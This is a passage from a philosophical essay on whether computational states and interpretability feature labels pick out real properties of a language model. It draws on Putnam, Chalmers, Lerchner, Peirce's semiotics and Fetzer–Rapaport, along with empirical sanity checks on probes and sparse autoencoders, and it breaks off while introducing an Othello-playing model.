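Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a program also specifies what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose people pay at a station turnstile and walk through one at a time all morning, so it alternates between locked and unlocked. The rock's a and b can match that sequence. But if someone had pushed the turnstile without paying, it would have stayed locked, and nothing in the grouping of the rock's minutes corresponds to this. The rock does not even go from a to b reliably. If someone had moved it into the sun at 12:03, it might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither a nor b.

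This requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers showed that an object implements every automaton without input if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Adding input helps, but some automata are still too easy to implement. If a device that outputs zero for every number also had a dial and a record of all its inputs, it would count as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and outputs zero either way.

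Chalmers therefore requires the program's states to have parts that can vary independently, each with its own region of the physical system. A Putnam-style imitation can meet this condition only if every part contains a record of every other part. With three parts, the imitation would triple in size at each step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition still counts these impossibly large objects as running the program. He suggests adding a condition, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism must produce each transition.

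A computer running a language model meets the requirement without any such trick. An engineer can change one number in the state at "bridge" and work out from the code what the next layer will calculate.

But more than one description of a system can meet the requirement. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton. Observers can choose which one to describe, but their choice doesn't affect whether the description is true. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir points out that even Chalmers's account allows one system to implement several complex automata at once.

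A different objection is that events that never happen should make no difference to what a system is doing now. Bishop pressed it in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) against Chalmers, who had already noted a version by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. It seems odd that cutting a connection that was doing nothing at the time could end a conscious system's experience. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who explains consciousness by computation, but it matters less for labels, because someone who labels a feature "bridge" is already claiming that it would respond to bridge passages the model hasn't processed yet.

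### The mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), by a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the observer a larger role. It argues that no program can be conscious, but its main premise is about computational states in general, so the premise also applies to features.

Lerchner starts from the usual definition of running a program. A machine passes from physical state p to physical state p′, while the program passes from abstract state A to abstract state A′. The machine runs the program if a mapping, f, pairs them correctly:

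f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

In a pocket calculator, p might be a pattern of voltages and A the number 7.

Lerchner then argues that the abstract states are concepts, which exist only in beings that have formed them from experience. A person gets the concept of red by seeing many red things and picking out what those experiences share. A computer program can sort pictures and find the centre of a cluster of red ones, but Lerchner regards that centre as a location in a space of numbers, not a concept. The mapping links the machine's voltages to the concepts of an experiencing agent, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker. Lerchner concludes that the mapping must therefore be in the mapmaker's mind, not in the machine.

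Lerchner distinguishes two processes to answer the objection that chips have distinct states without anybody's help. Discretization is the physical process by which a transistor settles at a stable voltage and stays there despite small disturbances. Alphabetization is the assignment of such voltages to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and only a mapmaker can do it. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts physically alters the chip but doesn't change the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as 1.

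Lerchner's example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Read with one key, the series is a melody; with another, the same melody backwards; and with a third, a list of stock prices. Nothing about the voltages favours any of these keys. Lerchner extends this to neural networks, arguing that anyone who calls a physical state a "hidden state" has already alphabetized it. Feature 2,041's strength of 8.2 in the ferry sentence would then exist only for people who treat certain voltages as digits. Lerchner concludes that computation cannot produce experience, because it depends on a mapmaker who has experience.

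### Describing a state and having one

Lerchner is right that nobody can describe a machine as running a program without some mapping. But every description needs somebody to give it. People need the concept of height to say that Ben Nevis is higher than Snowdon, yet it was higher before there were any people. Lerchner's conclusion requires showing that the machine itself would lack the states if nobody had the mapping.

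An engineer who sorts a chip's voltages into two groups can choose the groups' names, but the circuit constrains which voltages belong in each. In a working chip, the next transistor responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, so an engineer who drew the boundary at 2.05 volts would expect a difference that never appears.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) develops this reply by distinguishing renaming a state from claiming that it has a certain causal role. Swapping the names 0 and 1 throughout changes no prediction about the circuit, so experiments cannot test the names. They can test a claim about causal role, because such a claim implies that changing the state will have a particular effect. Lerchner could answer that deciding which changes to try is itself a way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that experiments can show such a decision to be a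 bad one, unlike a choice of names.

They concede that researchers must first decide where the system ends, which variables to measure and which changes to allow. The system's own behaviour determines how finely to divide its states only after researchers have made those choices. This concession matters, but geology and medicine depend on similar decisions, and few people conclude that researchers in those fields create what they study.

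The melody example still has some force, even though a single series of voltages leaves out how the device would have behaved in other circumstances, where a music player and a stock ticker would usually differ. Even the complete pattern of causes can be read in two ways, since an "and" gate becomes an "or" gate if true and false trade places. Lerchner's argument therefore supports Newman's conclusion that structure does not settle what a state is about, but it does not show that an experiencing observer has to settle it. A history of training could do so instead, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue. Lerchner even grants that a robot with sensors can link its internal symbols to things outside it, and denies only that this gives the symbols any experienced meaning. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that f can exist only in a mapmaker's mind, unless f involves more than reference.

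*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) defends Lerchner against the view that computation is a real property of physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto argue that if two different machines run the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to, and somebody has to decide which machines belong. In their view, even an accurate computational description is only a description of the mechanism.

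This argument proves too much, because it also applies to hearts. Human hearts and fish hearts belong to a common type, and somebody had to decide what counts as a heart. Yet Searle, whom Bishop and Nasuto cite in support, treats it as a plain fact that hearts pump blood. Bishop and Nasuto also argue that a machine's states have no significance for the machine, because it has no metabolism to maintain and so nothing at stake. That is a separate claim, since a state could have a definite causal role, and even an object, without mattering to the system that has it.

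Ma and Kanai's defence of computation does not extend to labels such as "bridge". They count reading a hidden state as "cat" as an interpretation that depends on an observer, like calling a voltage 1. But researchers seldom use "bridge" only as a name for feature 2,041, which no passage could prove wrong. They also use it to describe what activates the feature, and so predict that the feature will respond to a new passage about a viaduct but not to one about whist. By Ma and Kanai's own test, a label used this way is a claim about the model, because it can be wrong.

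### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that labels for what a system's states represent can be useful without being facts about the system. On her account, the core of a computational theory of vision is the mathematical function that some part of the brain calculates. When scientists add that the result represents the edge of an object, they are giving a gloss, an informal explanation of how calculating this function helps an animal see in its normal surroundings. Which gloss they choose depends partly on what they want to explain. A biologist who studies diet may say that a cell in a frog's brain represents flies, while one who studies optics may say that it represents small, dark, moving spots.

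Not everyone accepts that this leaves the computation itself unaffected. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* restates a charge from *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that Egan treats a computational model as if it were the system being modeled. Egan denies this.

Her view fits the way researchers label features, since "bridge" and "crossings" may suit different purposes. It also explains how a label can help people understand a model even if nobody has established what the state refers to. But a label may be more than a gloss, since on the teleosemantic account a feature's training could give it an object regardless of which description people find useful. Few researchers have traced a feature's history through training, so "gloss" is the safer description for most labels.

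Researchers still need to test a label even if they call it a gloss. If a feature glossed as "deception" responds mostly to quotation marks, the gloss will mislead a safety team that relies on the feature.

### Labels that fit too easily

A probe can succeed because of what it learned itself rather than what the model learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to read parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then assigned each word an arbitrary category, so that "bridge" might always be 17 and "ferry" always 4, and trained the same kinds of probe to read these categories. ELMo could not have learned the categories, because the researchers had just made them up.

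A probe containing a small neural network was about 97 percent accurate on parts of speech and about 93 percent accurate on the arbitrary categories. It handled the arbitrary categories by recognising individual words and memorising the category assigned to each. A simpler probe, which only weighted and added the numbers in a state, did equally well on parts of speech but reached only about 71 percent on the arbitrary categories. The simpler probe's result is therefore better evidence that the states arrange words by part of speech. The states contained the information needed for both tasks, but the more flexible probe could construct almost any grouping from it.

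Features from sparse autoencoders need a different control, since the autoencoder isn't given categories to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion adjustable numbers, with randomised or untrained versions. In one set of copies, they replaced all these numbers with random ones of similar size. In another, they randomised everything except the lists of numbers that the model starts from for each token. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random list every time a token occurred, so that even two occurrences of "bridge" started from unrelated lists.

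They trained autoencoders on each version, and a larger language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. To score a label, they showed it to the larger model with passages in which some words were marked, and the model had to say whether the marked words really activated the feature. Only the control scored close to chance. Features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models.

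Even a random network does the same thing to "bridge" each time it appears, so a feature can respond to that token, and "the word bridge" is then a correct label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider range. The label scores did not reflect this difference, which is the one that matters for judging whether the model learned anything about bridges.

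In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, the features' directions stayed at random values throughout training. In another, random values largely determined which inputs activated each feature. A third let the directions change, but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted their features, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. When their features were used to make targeted changes to a model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

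The third version is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn a good deal in a space with thousands of dimensions. But if such different sets of features can get nearly the same scores, a high score is weak evidence that any one set is the model's own.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They made artificial states by adding together a few directions from a set of 3,200, using some directions much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in these states. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. In an easier version with equally common directions, the fourth recovered 99.9 percent and the other three almost none. Autoencoders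 can therefore recover the true directions, but accounting for most of the variation doesn't show that they have.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when researchers know exactly what a network does, they may find many incompatible explanations of how it does it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to search through the possible explanations. The researchers found many parts of a single network that could each perform the whole task alone, and many ways to read each part as a set of logic gates. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network, several different algorithms passed the causal tests.

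Two explanations of a network may give the same state different roles, or one may give it no role. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this need not matter if we only want an explanation to help us predict and control the network. It matters more to someone who says that the state *is* the network's representation of something.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues removed all limits on the mapping between a network's states and the steps of an algorithm. Their method searches for a mapping, then takes part of the network's state from one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

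Researchers also did this in practice with randomly initialised language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". These models cannot do the task, but the translation between their states and the correct algorithm still passed the test 100 percent of the time.

This result is more troubling than Putnam's rock because Putnam's mapping covered only what happened between 12:00 and 12:07, while these translations also correctly predicted what happened when the researchers changed the states. So if f can be arbitrarily complicated, a mapping can meet Chalmers's requirement without being a discovery. Chalmers had noticed a similar gap in his definition, but thought it applied only to objects too large to exist.

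The remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as directions and weighted sums. Researchers then need some reason to think that models store information this simply. If a simple mapping works on new data, that is some evidence that they do.

### Two labels for one feature

Suppose one researcher labels feature 2,041 "bridges" and another labels it "bottlenecks", meaning places where a single closure would stop traffic. They collect 200 passages, use each label to predict whether the feature will be active, and count the correct predictions:

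| Subject of the passages | Number | Feature active | "Bridges" correct | "Bottlenecks" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road and railway bridges | 92 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Bridges without traffic | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tunnels and mountain passes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Other subjects | 100 | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 200 | 97 | 191 | 193 |

The label "bridges" is right for 95.5 percent of the passages, and "bottlenecks" is right for 96.5 percent. Either researcher could publish a label with a high score. The scores are close because the two labels give the same prediction for 192 of the passages.

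The researchers then collect 100 new passages for which the two labels predict different activity. Fifty are about bridges without traffic, such as a ruined arch in a field or an ornamental bridge in a garden, and the feature is active on 8 of them. The other fifty are about tunnels and passes, and the feature is active on 41 of them. "Bridges" correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 17 passages, 8 in the first group and 9 in the second, and "bottlenecks" does so for the other 83.

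The first label was wrong even when it scored 95.5 percent, and ordinary text contained too few of the cases that would have revealed the error. More ordinary text would have made the score more precise without improving the label. The second label may fail too, if someone thinks of a rival such as "news of road closures" and finds passages that fit only one of the two labels.

### What makes a label a discovery

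Held-out prediction, meaning prediction on text that nobody used to choose the label, is nearly essential because almost anyone can find a phrase that fits twenty passages after reading them. The two researchers chose their labels before they saw the 100 new passages, so either researcher's predictions could turn out wrong.

The mapping must also be simple enough that it can't supply the answer itself. For feature 2,041, it consists of one direction and one threshold. If the researchers had needed a large neural network to extract "bottlenecks" from the model's states, they would have had to check whether the same network could also extract arbitrary categories.

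A random-network baseline shows how much of a label's success depends on training. Suppose the researchers randomise a copy of the model and look for the feature that best fits "bottlenecks". They find one that responds to the word "bridge". The label is right about this feature on 90 percent of the original 200 passages, because most passages about bottlenecks contain that word. On the 100 disputed passages, the feature is still active for garden bridges and inactive for mountain passes, so the label is right only 6 percent of the time. The label's 83 percent accuracy for feature 2,041 must therefore reflect something the model learned.

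When a label passes these checks, researchers have discovered something about the information a state carries. If nobody had trained the autoencoder or read the passages, the model would still have calculated the same numbers, and its activation along that direction would still have risen for tunnels and busy bridges. Researchers supplied the English word and the decision to treat that direction as one unit. To claim that the state refers to bottlenecks, they would also need support from its history, because a feature that merely correlates with bottlenecks could pass the same checks.

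## Whether a computer can interpret its own signs

If feature 2,041 carried information about traffic bottlenecks and survived training for that reason, it would have an object, but Peirce also requires an interpretant. So far the only interpretant is the thought of the researcher who read the passages and chose the label. People asked whether a computer could produce its own interpretant well before today's language models appeared, and the philosopher James Fetzer and the computer scientist William Rapaport have argued about it most directly.

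### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer calls something a semiotic system if things can stand for other things *for that system*. Konderak (2015), in *On a Cognitive Model of Semiosis*, reports his example of a pocket calculator, whose numerals mean something to the people who read them and nothing to the calculator. Fetzer thinks ordinary digital computers are in the same position. He writes of "marks", a neutral word for patterns considered apart from any meaning. Rapaport, in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

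1. Computers manipulate marks according to their shapes, sizes and relative locations.
2. These properties have causal effects on the computer, but they do not stand for anything for the computer.
3. Minds work by using signs that stand for other things for those minds.
4. Therefore computers are not semiotic systems, and they do not have minds.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second half of premise 2. Premise 1 gives that half little support, because a nerve cell also responds to chemicals and voltages regardless of what they stand for, yet Fetzer does not conclude that people cannot use signs.

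Fetzer further argues that in a mind, a sign affects its user and also has a "grounding" relation to the thing it stands for, which can be resemblance, cause and effect, or habit. (These are the relations behind Peirce's icons, indices and symbols.) In a computer, an input affects the program, which produces an output, but Fetzer finds no grounding relation between input and output. Rapaport replies that an input need not stand for the output. If someone types "Is the Forth Bridge open?", the words stand for a bridge in Scotland and not for the answer "Yes", so the lack of a grounding relation between question and answer does not prove Fetzer's point.

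Fetzer's test for a sign is more useful than his diagram. According to Konderak, Fetzer holds that a mark is a sign for a system only if it affects what the system does, or would do, *because* it stands for something else. A red light stops a driver who knows the rules of the road, whereas a fallen tree stops the car just by blocking its way.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport bases his reply on three principles, which he calls internalism, syntacticism and recursive understanding.

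Internalism is the view that anything that thinks has direct access only to its own internal representations of outside objects. When someone looks at a pink ice cube, light enters the eye and nerve cells fire, but nothing in the brain is pink or cubic. A robot with a camera could build an internal description of the ice cube and connect that description with the words "ice cube". The person and the robot can both pick up the ice cube, but neither can compare its representations directly with the object itself.

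Syntacticism depends on a broad definition of "syntax". For Rapaport, syntax covers any relation within one collection of marks, while semantics covers relations between two collections, such as words and things. The robot has one internal mark for the words "ice cube" and another for the ice cube it sees. Both marks belong to the same collection, so the relation between the words and their meaning becomes a relation between marks, which a computer can process.

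Understanding is recursive when it depends on understanding something else. For example, people can understand a city through a map only if they already understand maps. This chain cannot go on forever, so Rapaport argues that people must understand some collection of things in terms of itself, by getting used to how its members are related.

Rapaport then argues in several ways that computers interpret signs. The shortest argument comes from Lorenzo Incardona. A semiotic system carries out a process that leads from a mark to an interpretant. An algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, leads from an input to an output, and computers run algorithms, so computers are semiotic systems. This argument is too permissive, because it would also make a pocket calculator a semiotic system. It also leaves out the object. Rapaport concedes that he uses "interpretation" only for the relation between the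 sign and the interpretant, which is just part of what Peirce meant by semiosis. A program that alphabetizes surnames, for example, goes from marks to marks, and whose names they are makes no difference to the result.

Rapaport's case about arithmetic is stronger. A calculator can find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 without understanding the calculation. Rapaport thinks a program could understand it if it also had the relevant definitions and could explain its reasoning as well as a student can. Albert Goldfain adds that such a program could create its own marks for numbers by counting things. It might use "b4532" for one and "b182" for two, which would mean nothing to a user who did not know their order. The program could calculate with these marks before anyone matched them to 1 and 2. If so, the marks, unlike those on a calculator's display, do not get their role from a user's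 reading of them.

Rapaport also discusses Fetzer's red light and agrees that storing the rule is not enough. IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could store and retrieve such facts, yet nobody would say that a red light stood for anything to Watson. But Rapaport concludes that the light can stand for braking to a computer that uses the rule to drive a vehicle.

### What "for the system" means

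Rapaport and Fetzer mean different things by "for the system". Rapaport's example is Cassie, a program that reads English sentences and stores what it learns as a network of linked nodes. In *How minds can be computational systems* (1998), Rapaport accepts that outside things cause some of Cassie's nodes. But because Cassie has no direct access to those things, he argues that what a node means for Cassie is its location in the whole network, not the outside thing. Fetzer wants the connection with the outside thing itself to explain what the system does.

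Two copies of Cassie could have identical networks, one built from reports about the Humber Bridge and the other from a novel about an invented bridge. For Rapaport, the corresponding nodes mean the same thing to both programs. Fetzer can say that only one program has a node that stands for the Humber Bridge.

Rapaport's version is open to Newman's objection, since a node's place in a network does not determine what the node stands for. He can accept this because he treats outside reference as a separate matter. But then he has shown only that a mark can have a role within a system, whereas Fetzer asked whether it could stand for something *else*. If a causal connection or a habit is enough to ground a sign in a person, Fetzer needs to explain why it would not be enough in a computer that detects red lights and brakes for them. His premise is convincing for pocket calculators but not for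 computers in general.

### Machines that learn

Konderak thinks some artificial agents interpret signs and others do not. Peirce held that a sign stands for its object only in some respect. Konderak illustrates this with a Woody Allen joke about a man who takes a speed-reading course, reads *War and Peace* in twenty minutes and reports, "It involves Russia." The man has picked out one uninformative aspect of the book. To count as an interpreter, Konderak therefore argues, an agent must choose the respect itself, guided by its own knowledge and aims, and must learn and revise its beliefs.

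He argues that agents of Cassie's type meet these conditions. For example, an agent might have a node for Russia, recorded as a big country, and then read about "the country that *War and Peace* is about". If its network also records that the novel is set in Russia, it adds the new information to that node. Otherwise it creates a new one. The same words therefore have different effects depending on what the agent has learned. Konderak identifies the interpretant with the part of the network around the node that the agent uses on that occasion.

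The semiotician Claus Emmeche objected that representations in artificial intelligence are fixed pairs of symbols and things, whereas interpretation is an open-ended process. Konderak answers that these agents keep adding, removing and reconnecting nodes. That is a fair answer to the claim that the representations are fixed, but a spreadsheet also recalculates many cells when someone changes one. Konderak still has to explain why using the nodes around "Russia" amounts to taking the word to stand for Russia.

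*Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded* (Nöth, 2008) approaches the problem through Peirce's distinction between efficient and final causes. An efficient cause is an event that directly brings about the next one. A final cause is an end that a process tends towards and could reach in more than one way. For example, someone who wants to warn a friend about a closed road can phone, write or shout. The warning is the final cause, and the vibrating air or the ink is an efficient cause.

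Nöth argues that a machine whose input completely determines its output works by efficient causes only and is capable of quasi-semiosis, which resembles the action of signs but produces no genuine interpretant. Machines that learn, correct themselves or find their way by trial and error show what he calls "rudiments of semiosis". He expects differences of degree between quasi-semiosis and semiosis because Peirce rejected any sharp division between mind and matter. Short, by contrast, draws a line between living things and the rest of the physical world.

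Learning is a more promising test of interpretation than determinism, because it can make a system's responses depend on how well earlier responses worked. Determinism seems to be the wrong test. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the input does not fix the output, but turning off the randomness would not remove any ability they have to interpret signs. Adding randomness to a thermostat would not give it that ability either.

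Nöth also sees more interpretation in Searle's Chinese Room than Searle did. The person in the room treats the characters as icons when matching them by shape, and interprets indices when rearranging them as the instructions direct. But these icons and indices refer only to other things inside the room. The person lacks what Peirce called collateral observation, previous acquaintance with the things the Chinese words denote.

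Nöth set a lower standard in an earlier paper, *Representation in semiotics and in computer science* (1997). There he counted a computer's translation of "Spot is a dog" into the logical formula Dog(Spot) as an interpretant, since a new sign translates an old one. The translation has no connection with any actual dog. For a connection with real objects, he looked to a robot that learns from its encounters with obstacles and changes its representation of its surroundings. The robot would still do better under Nöth's later standard, but a fixed translation program would count only as quasi-semiosis.

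### Chains of pairs

Lidov (2019), in *Genuine Triadicity in Computation, Cognition and Consciousness*, finds no demonstration that computers or simple organisms have three-way relations that do not break down into pairs. One of his examples is a cockroach that escapes a rolled-up newspaper. The newspaper pushes a wave of air ahead of it, which moves tiny hairs on the insect's underside. The hairs belong to nerve cells that reach directly into the leg muscles. Each step has one input and one output, and none requires the insect to have any idea of danger, though people may say that it recognised danger.

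Lidov makes a similar point about a calculator that displays 7 after someone enters 3 + 4. The calculator produces the number but does not take it *as a sum*. In his view, an interpretant supplies this "as". For example, a turkey can represent Thanksgiving as a feast without representing it as a day off work.

Lidov also considers a program that finds an oval in a picture, detects two highlights that could be eyes, and directs its sensors to look for a mouth. This program is hard to describe without saying it has a hypothesis. He nevertheless thinks its computations reduce to inputs paired with outputs. He is less sure about learning programs, because he does not know how their hidden parts work.

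A human brain could fail this test too. At a small enough scale, one nerve cell affects another and nothing interprets anything as a sum. Similarly, a description of only the movements of hands and a book would leave out the giving in Peirce's example of a gift. A process that consists of paired events could therefore still involve a three-way relation at a larger scale. Lidov's result still puts the burden of proof on those who say that a computer interprets signs. They have to identify something it does that would not make sense if each state merely caused the next.

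### What an interpretant adds to an effect

Peirce requires an interpretant to be related to the connection between sign and object, which suggests checking whether a system's response to a sign depends on that connection. Suppose a gardener learns that a neighbour has been making fake molehills as a joke. The next mound looks like the others, but the gardener no longer concludes that there is a mole, because mounds are no longer reliably connected to moles. A lawnmower that hits the mound will jam whether a mole or the neighbour made it.

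The difference may be whether a habit can be revised. Training constantly revises a model's habits, because each adjustment to its numbers changes how it will respond to similar text. Those numbers stay fixed during ordinary use, but the model can still adapt temporarily. If a user explains that "Bridge" is a colleague's surname, the model can treat the word as a name for as long as the explanation remains in its input.

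*Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a passive change of meaning, which depends on researchers supplying new data, from a change that someone makes for a purpose, as when mathematicians extended the concept of number to include complex numbers. Training is passive in this sense. Revision alone is also not enough for interpretation, because a stream deepens its channel, and the channel then changes where the water flows, without the stream interpreting anything.

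Sensitivity to error is more demanding. Training reduces a model's errors, but at first these are errors in predicting text, and the training program, not the model, measures them. When the model is in use, nothing measures its errors unless the input reveals them. For example, a model might answer that a bridge is closed and then receive data from a traffic sensor showing that it is open. If the model then withdraws its answer, it has responded to a conflict between that answer and the bridge itself.

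Even so, not all error detection involves interpretation. A shop's till can use the last digit of a barcode to detect that it has misread the other digits, and the check works the same way whatever the product is. Detecting an error supports a claim of interpretation only if the error concerns the object and not just the marks.

Purpose is central to Short's account of Peirce. Training tends towards a result that it can reach in different ways, since runs that start from different random numbers can produce models with similar abilities. But lower error is the engineers' goal, and a model need not pursue it. A trained model planning a lorry's route, however, may learn that one road is closed and try another. The goal comes from the user, but a purpose supplied by someone else can be enough, since a sheepdog trained to serve the shepherd's purposes still interprets the whistle. Purpose alone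 does not settle the matter, because a thermostat also works towards a set result, and Peirce contrasted that kind of regulation with the action of signs.

Of the candidates for what interpretation requires, a living body is the one a language model plainly lacks, both in training and in use. The semiotician Thomas Sebeok held that life and semiosis always go together. Lidov objects that this follows from how people define the terms, not from evidence, and he finds no interpretant in the reflex of a living cockroach. Bishop and Nasuto's point that a machine has nothing at stake is a stronger reason to deny that signs *matter* to a computer than to deny that a computer interprets them, since Peirce's general definition does not mention life.

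The most convincing test counts a response as an interpretant if it serves a purpose and would change given evidence that the sign is no longer connected to its object. The gardener passes, while the mower, the stream and the till do not. The test allows for degrees, as Nöth would expect, since an engineer could add a fault detector to a thermostat. But the detector would respond only to the faults it was built for, while a gardener can use almost any evidence about mounds and moles.

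Training may weaken or remove a feature that leads to wrong answers. This responds to a failed connection, but it changes how the model will process later passages and does not interpret the feature during the current one. A researcher could test the model in use by asking it to plan a lorry's route and including a report that a bridge has closed. Suppose feature 2,041 becomes active and the model chooses a detour. The researcher then adds that the report comes from a novel. If the feature remains active but the model returns to the original route, its use of the feature may depend on whether the report is connected with a real closure. The model may also have ignored the feature all along and relied on other information, which the researcher could rule out only by intervening on the feature.

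### Who supplies the interpretant in a conversation

Recent semiotic accounts of language models mostly deal with prompts and responses, and they disagree about where the interpretant comes from. In *Not Minds, but Signs*, Picca (2025) argues that a model produces sign-vehicles but has no access to their objects, and that meaning arises only when a human reader interprets the output in light of the prompt and its context. Picca compares the output to Luciano Berio's *Sequenza I*, a composition that leaves many decisions to the performer. If someone asks for Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence in the style of a stand-up comedian, the prompt specifies the topic and style, and the reader interprets the result.

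This account fits a person reading an essay or a poem, but it does not easily explain output that nobody reads. A model can write a program, run it, and use the resulting error message to find and correct the mistake before any person sees the work. This makes it harder to claim that the message has meaning only if a person reads it later. Picca's point about missing objects is also hard to reconcile with his approval of Piantadosi and Hill, who deny that meaning always requires reference.

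Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, treat the model as an interpreter. The prompt is the sign, and its object includes the user's intention and the topic the user wants to know about. The interpretant is the model's processing of the prompt together with its response, and the response then becomes a new sign for the user. They state that this involves statistical pattern matching, not conscious understanding. Friedman and Thellefsen (2025), in *The Peircean Theory of AI*, similarly describe generative AI as a system that has no subject but can still produce output that is significant in its context.

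Counting any output as an interpretant would be too broad, because a ticket machine would then interpret the button a passenger presses. Thellefsen and colleagues set a higher standard for successful communication, which requires a shared context, relevant background knowledge and confirmation that the intended meaning has come across. But in their account the user confirms this by judging whether the model's response was relevant or helpful, so a person carries out the step that most clearly distinguishes an interpretation from an effect.

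Santoro and colleagues had earlier proposed that symbols get their meaning from agreement among their users. They therefore suggested judging a machine by its behaviour, including whether it can accept existing conventions, invent useful new ones and deliberately change old ones. To develop these abilities, they recommended training machines through interaction with people. In one experiment they describe, people or programs in a virtual playroom gave others instructions such as "pick up the blue duck and bring it to the bedroom".

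Their proposal is closest to Saussure's because it makes meaning depend on a community. It may also assume what it is meant to explain, since two parties can agree on what a word stands for only if each can already take something as standing for something else. If agreement means only that their behaviour matches, two clocks that keep the same time would also count as agreeing. Agreement also explains symbols but not indices such as the molehill. Feature 2,041 does not depend on convention either, so a model could follow every human convention about the word "bridge" without interpreting that feature.

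## Checking whether a model uses and reads its own states

A model may never use the information that a probe finds in its states. Similarly, a chemist could extract information about the mill from a printed book's paper, but that information makes no difference to someone reading the story. If a probe reads "bridge" from a model's states, this shows only that the information is available to the probe. To find out whether the model's later layers use it, researchers have to change the state and see what the model does.

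### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a model's states represent a property of its input, such as which words are nouns, if they meet three conditions:

1. Information: the states carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: a state can get the property wrong.

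A successful probe is enough to meet the information condition. The information that a state h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words in a text are nouns, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new words shows that the states carry about 0.8 bits or more. It shows nothing about use.

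To test for use, a researcher removes the information and leaves the state otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse, it was using the information. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult, as Harding shows with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the model then rates both verbs about equally. The model may have been using that information, or the removal may also have damaged the state's information about the sentence's structure, so that the model can no longer tell which noun goes with the verb. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same readings before and after the removal.

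Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which BERT, a language model from 2018, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model has classed "waltzes" as a verb, and shifts its internal state towards "noun" without changing anything else. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success. For example, a rabbit that runs from every shadow is usually wrong that a fox is near, but it may live longer. This is a good reason not to infer accuracy from success, but Peirce's signs can misrepresent their objects, so anyone looking for them needs the condition. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises a harder problem,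 which is that the mistake has to be a mistake by the system's own standard, not an outside interpreter's. A language model that accurately predicts the next words of a false text has done what its training rewarded. Harding's test works best where the task itself has right and wrong answers, as a board game does.

### Predicting what a change will do

Damaging a model's states almost anywhere can make its output worse, so a convincing test has to predict a specific change. Suppose a model reads that a bridge has closed and plans 100 lorry routes, 92 of which avoid the bridge. A researcher predicts that setting feature 2,041, which is active throughout, to zero will send lorries back over the closed bridge but will not affect whether the routes respect weight limits. After the change, only 31 routes avoid the bridge, and the routes respect weight limits as well as they did before.

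The researcher then makes an equally large change in a random direction. If only 35 routes avoid the bridge, the first result may just show that the model plans badly when someone disturbs its states. If 90 avoid it, the researcher has good evidence that the model was using the feature.

### A model that learned Othello

Researchers first carried out most of this procedure convincingly on the Othello model mentioned earlier. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and trapped discs change colour.

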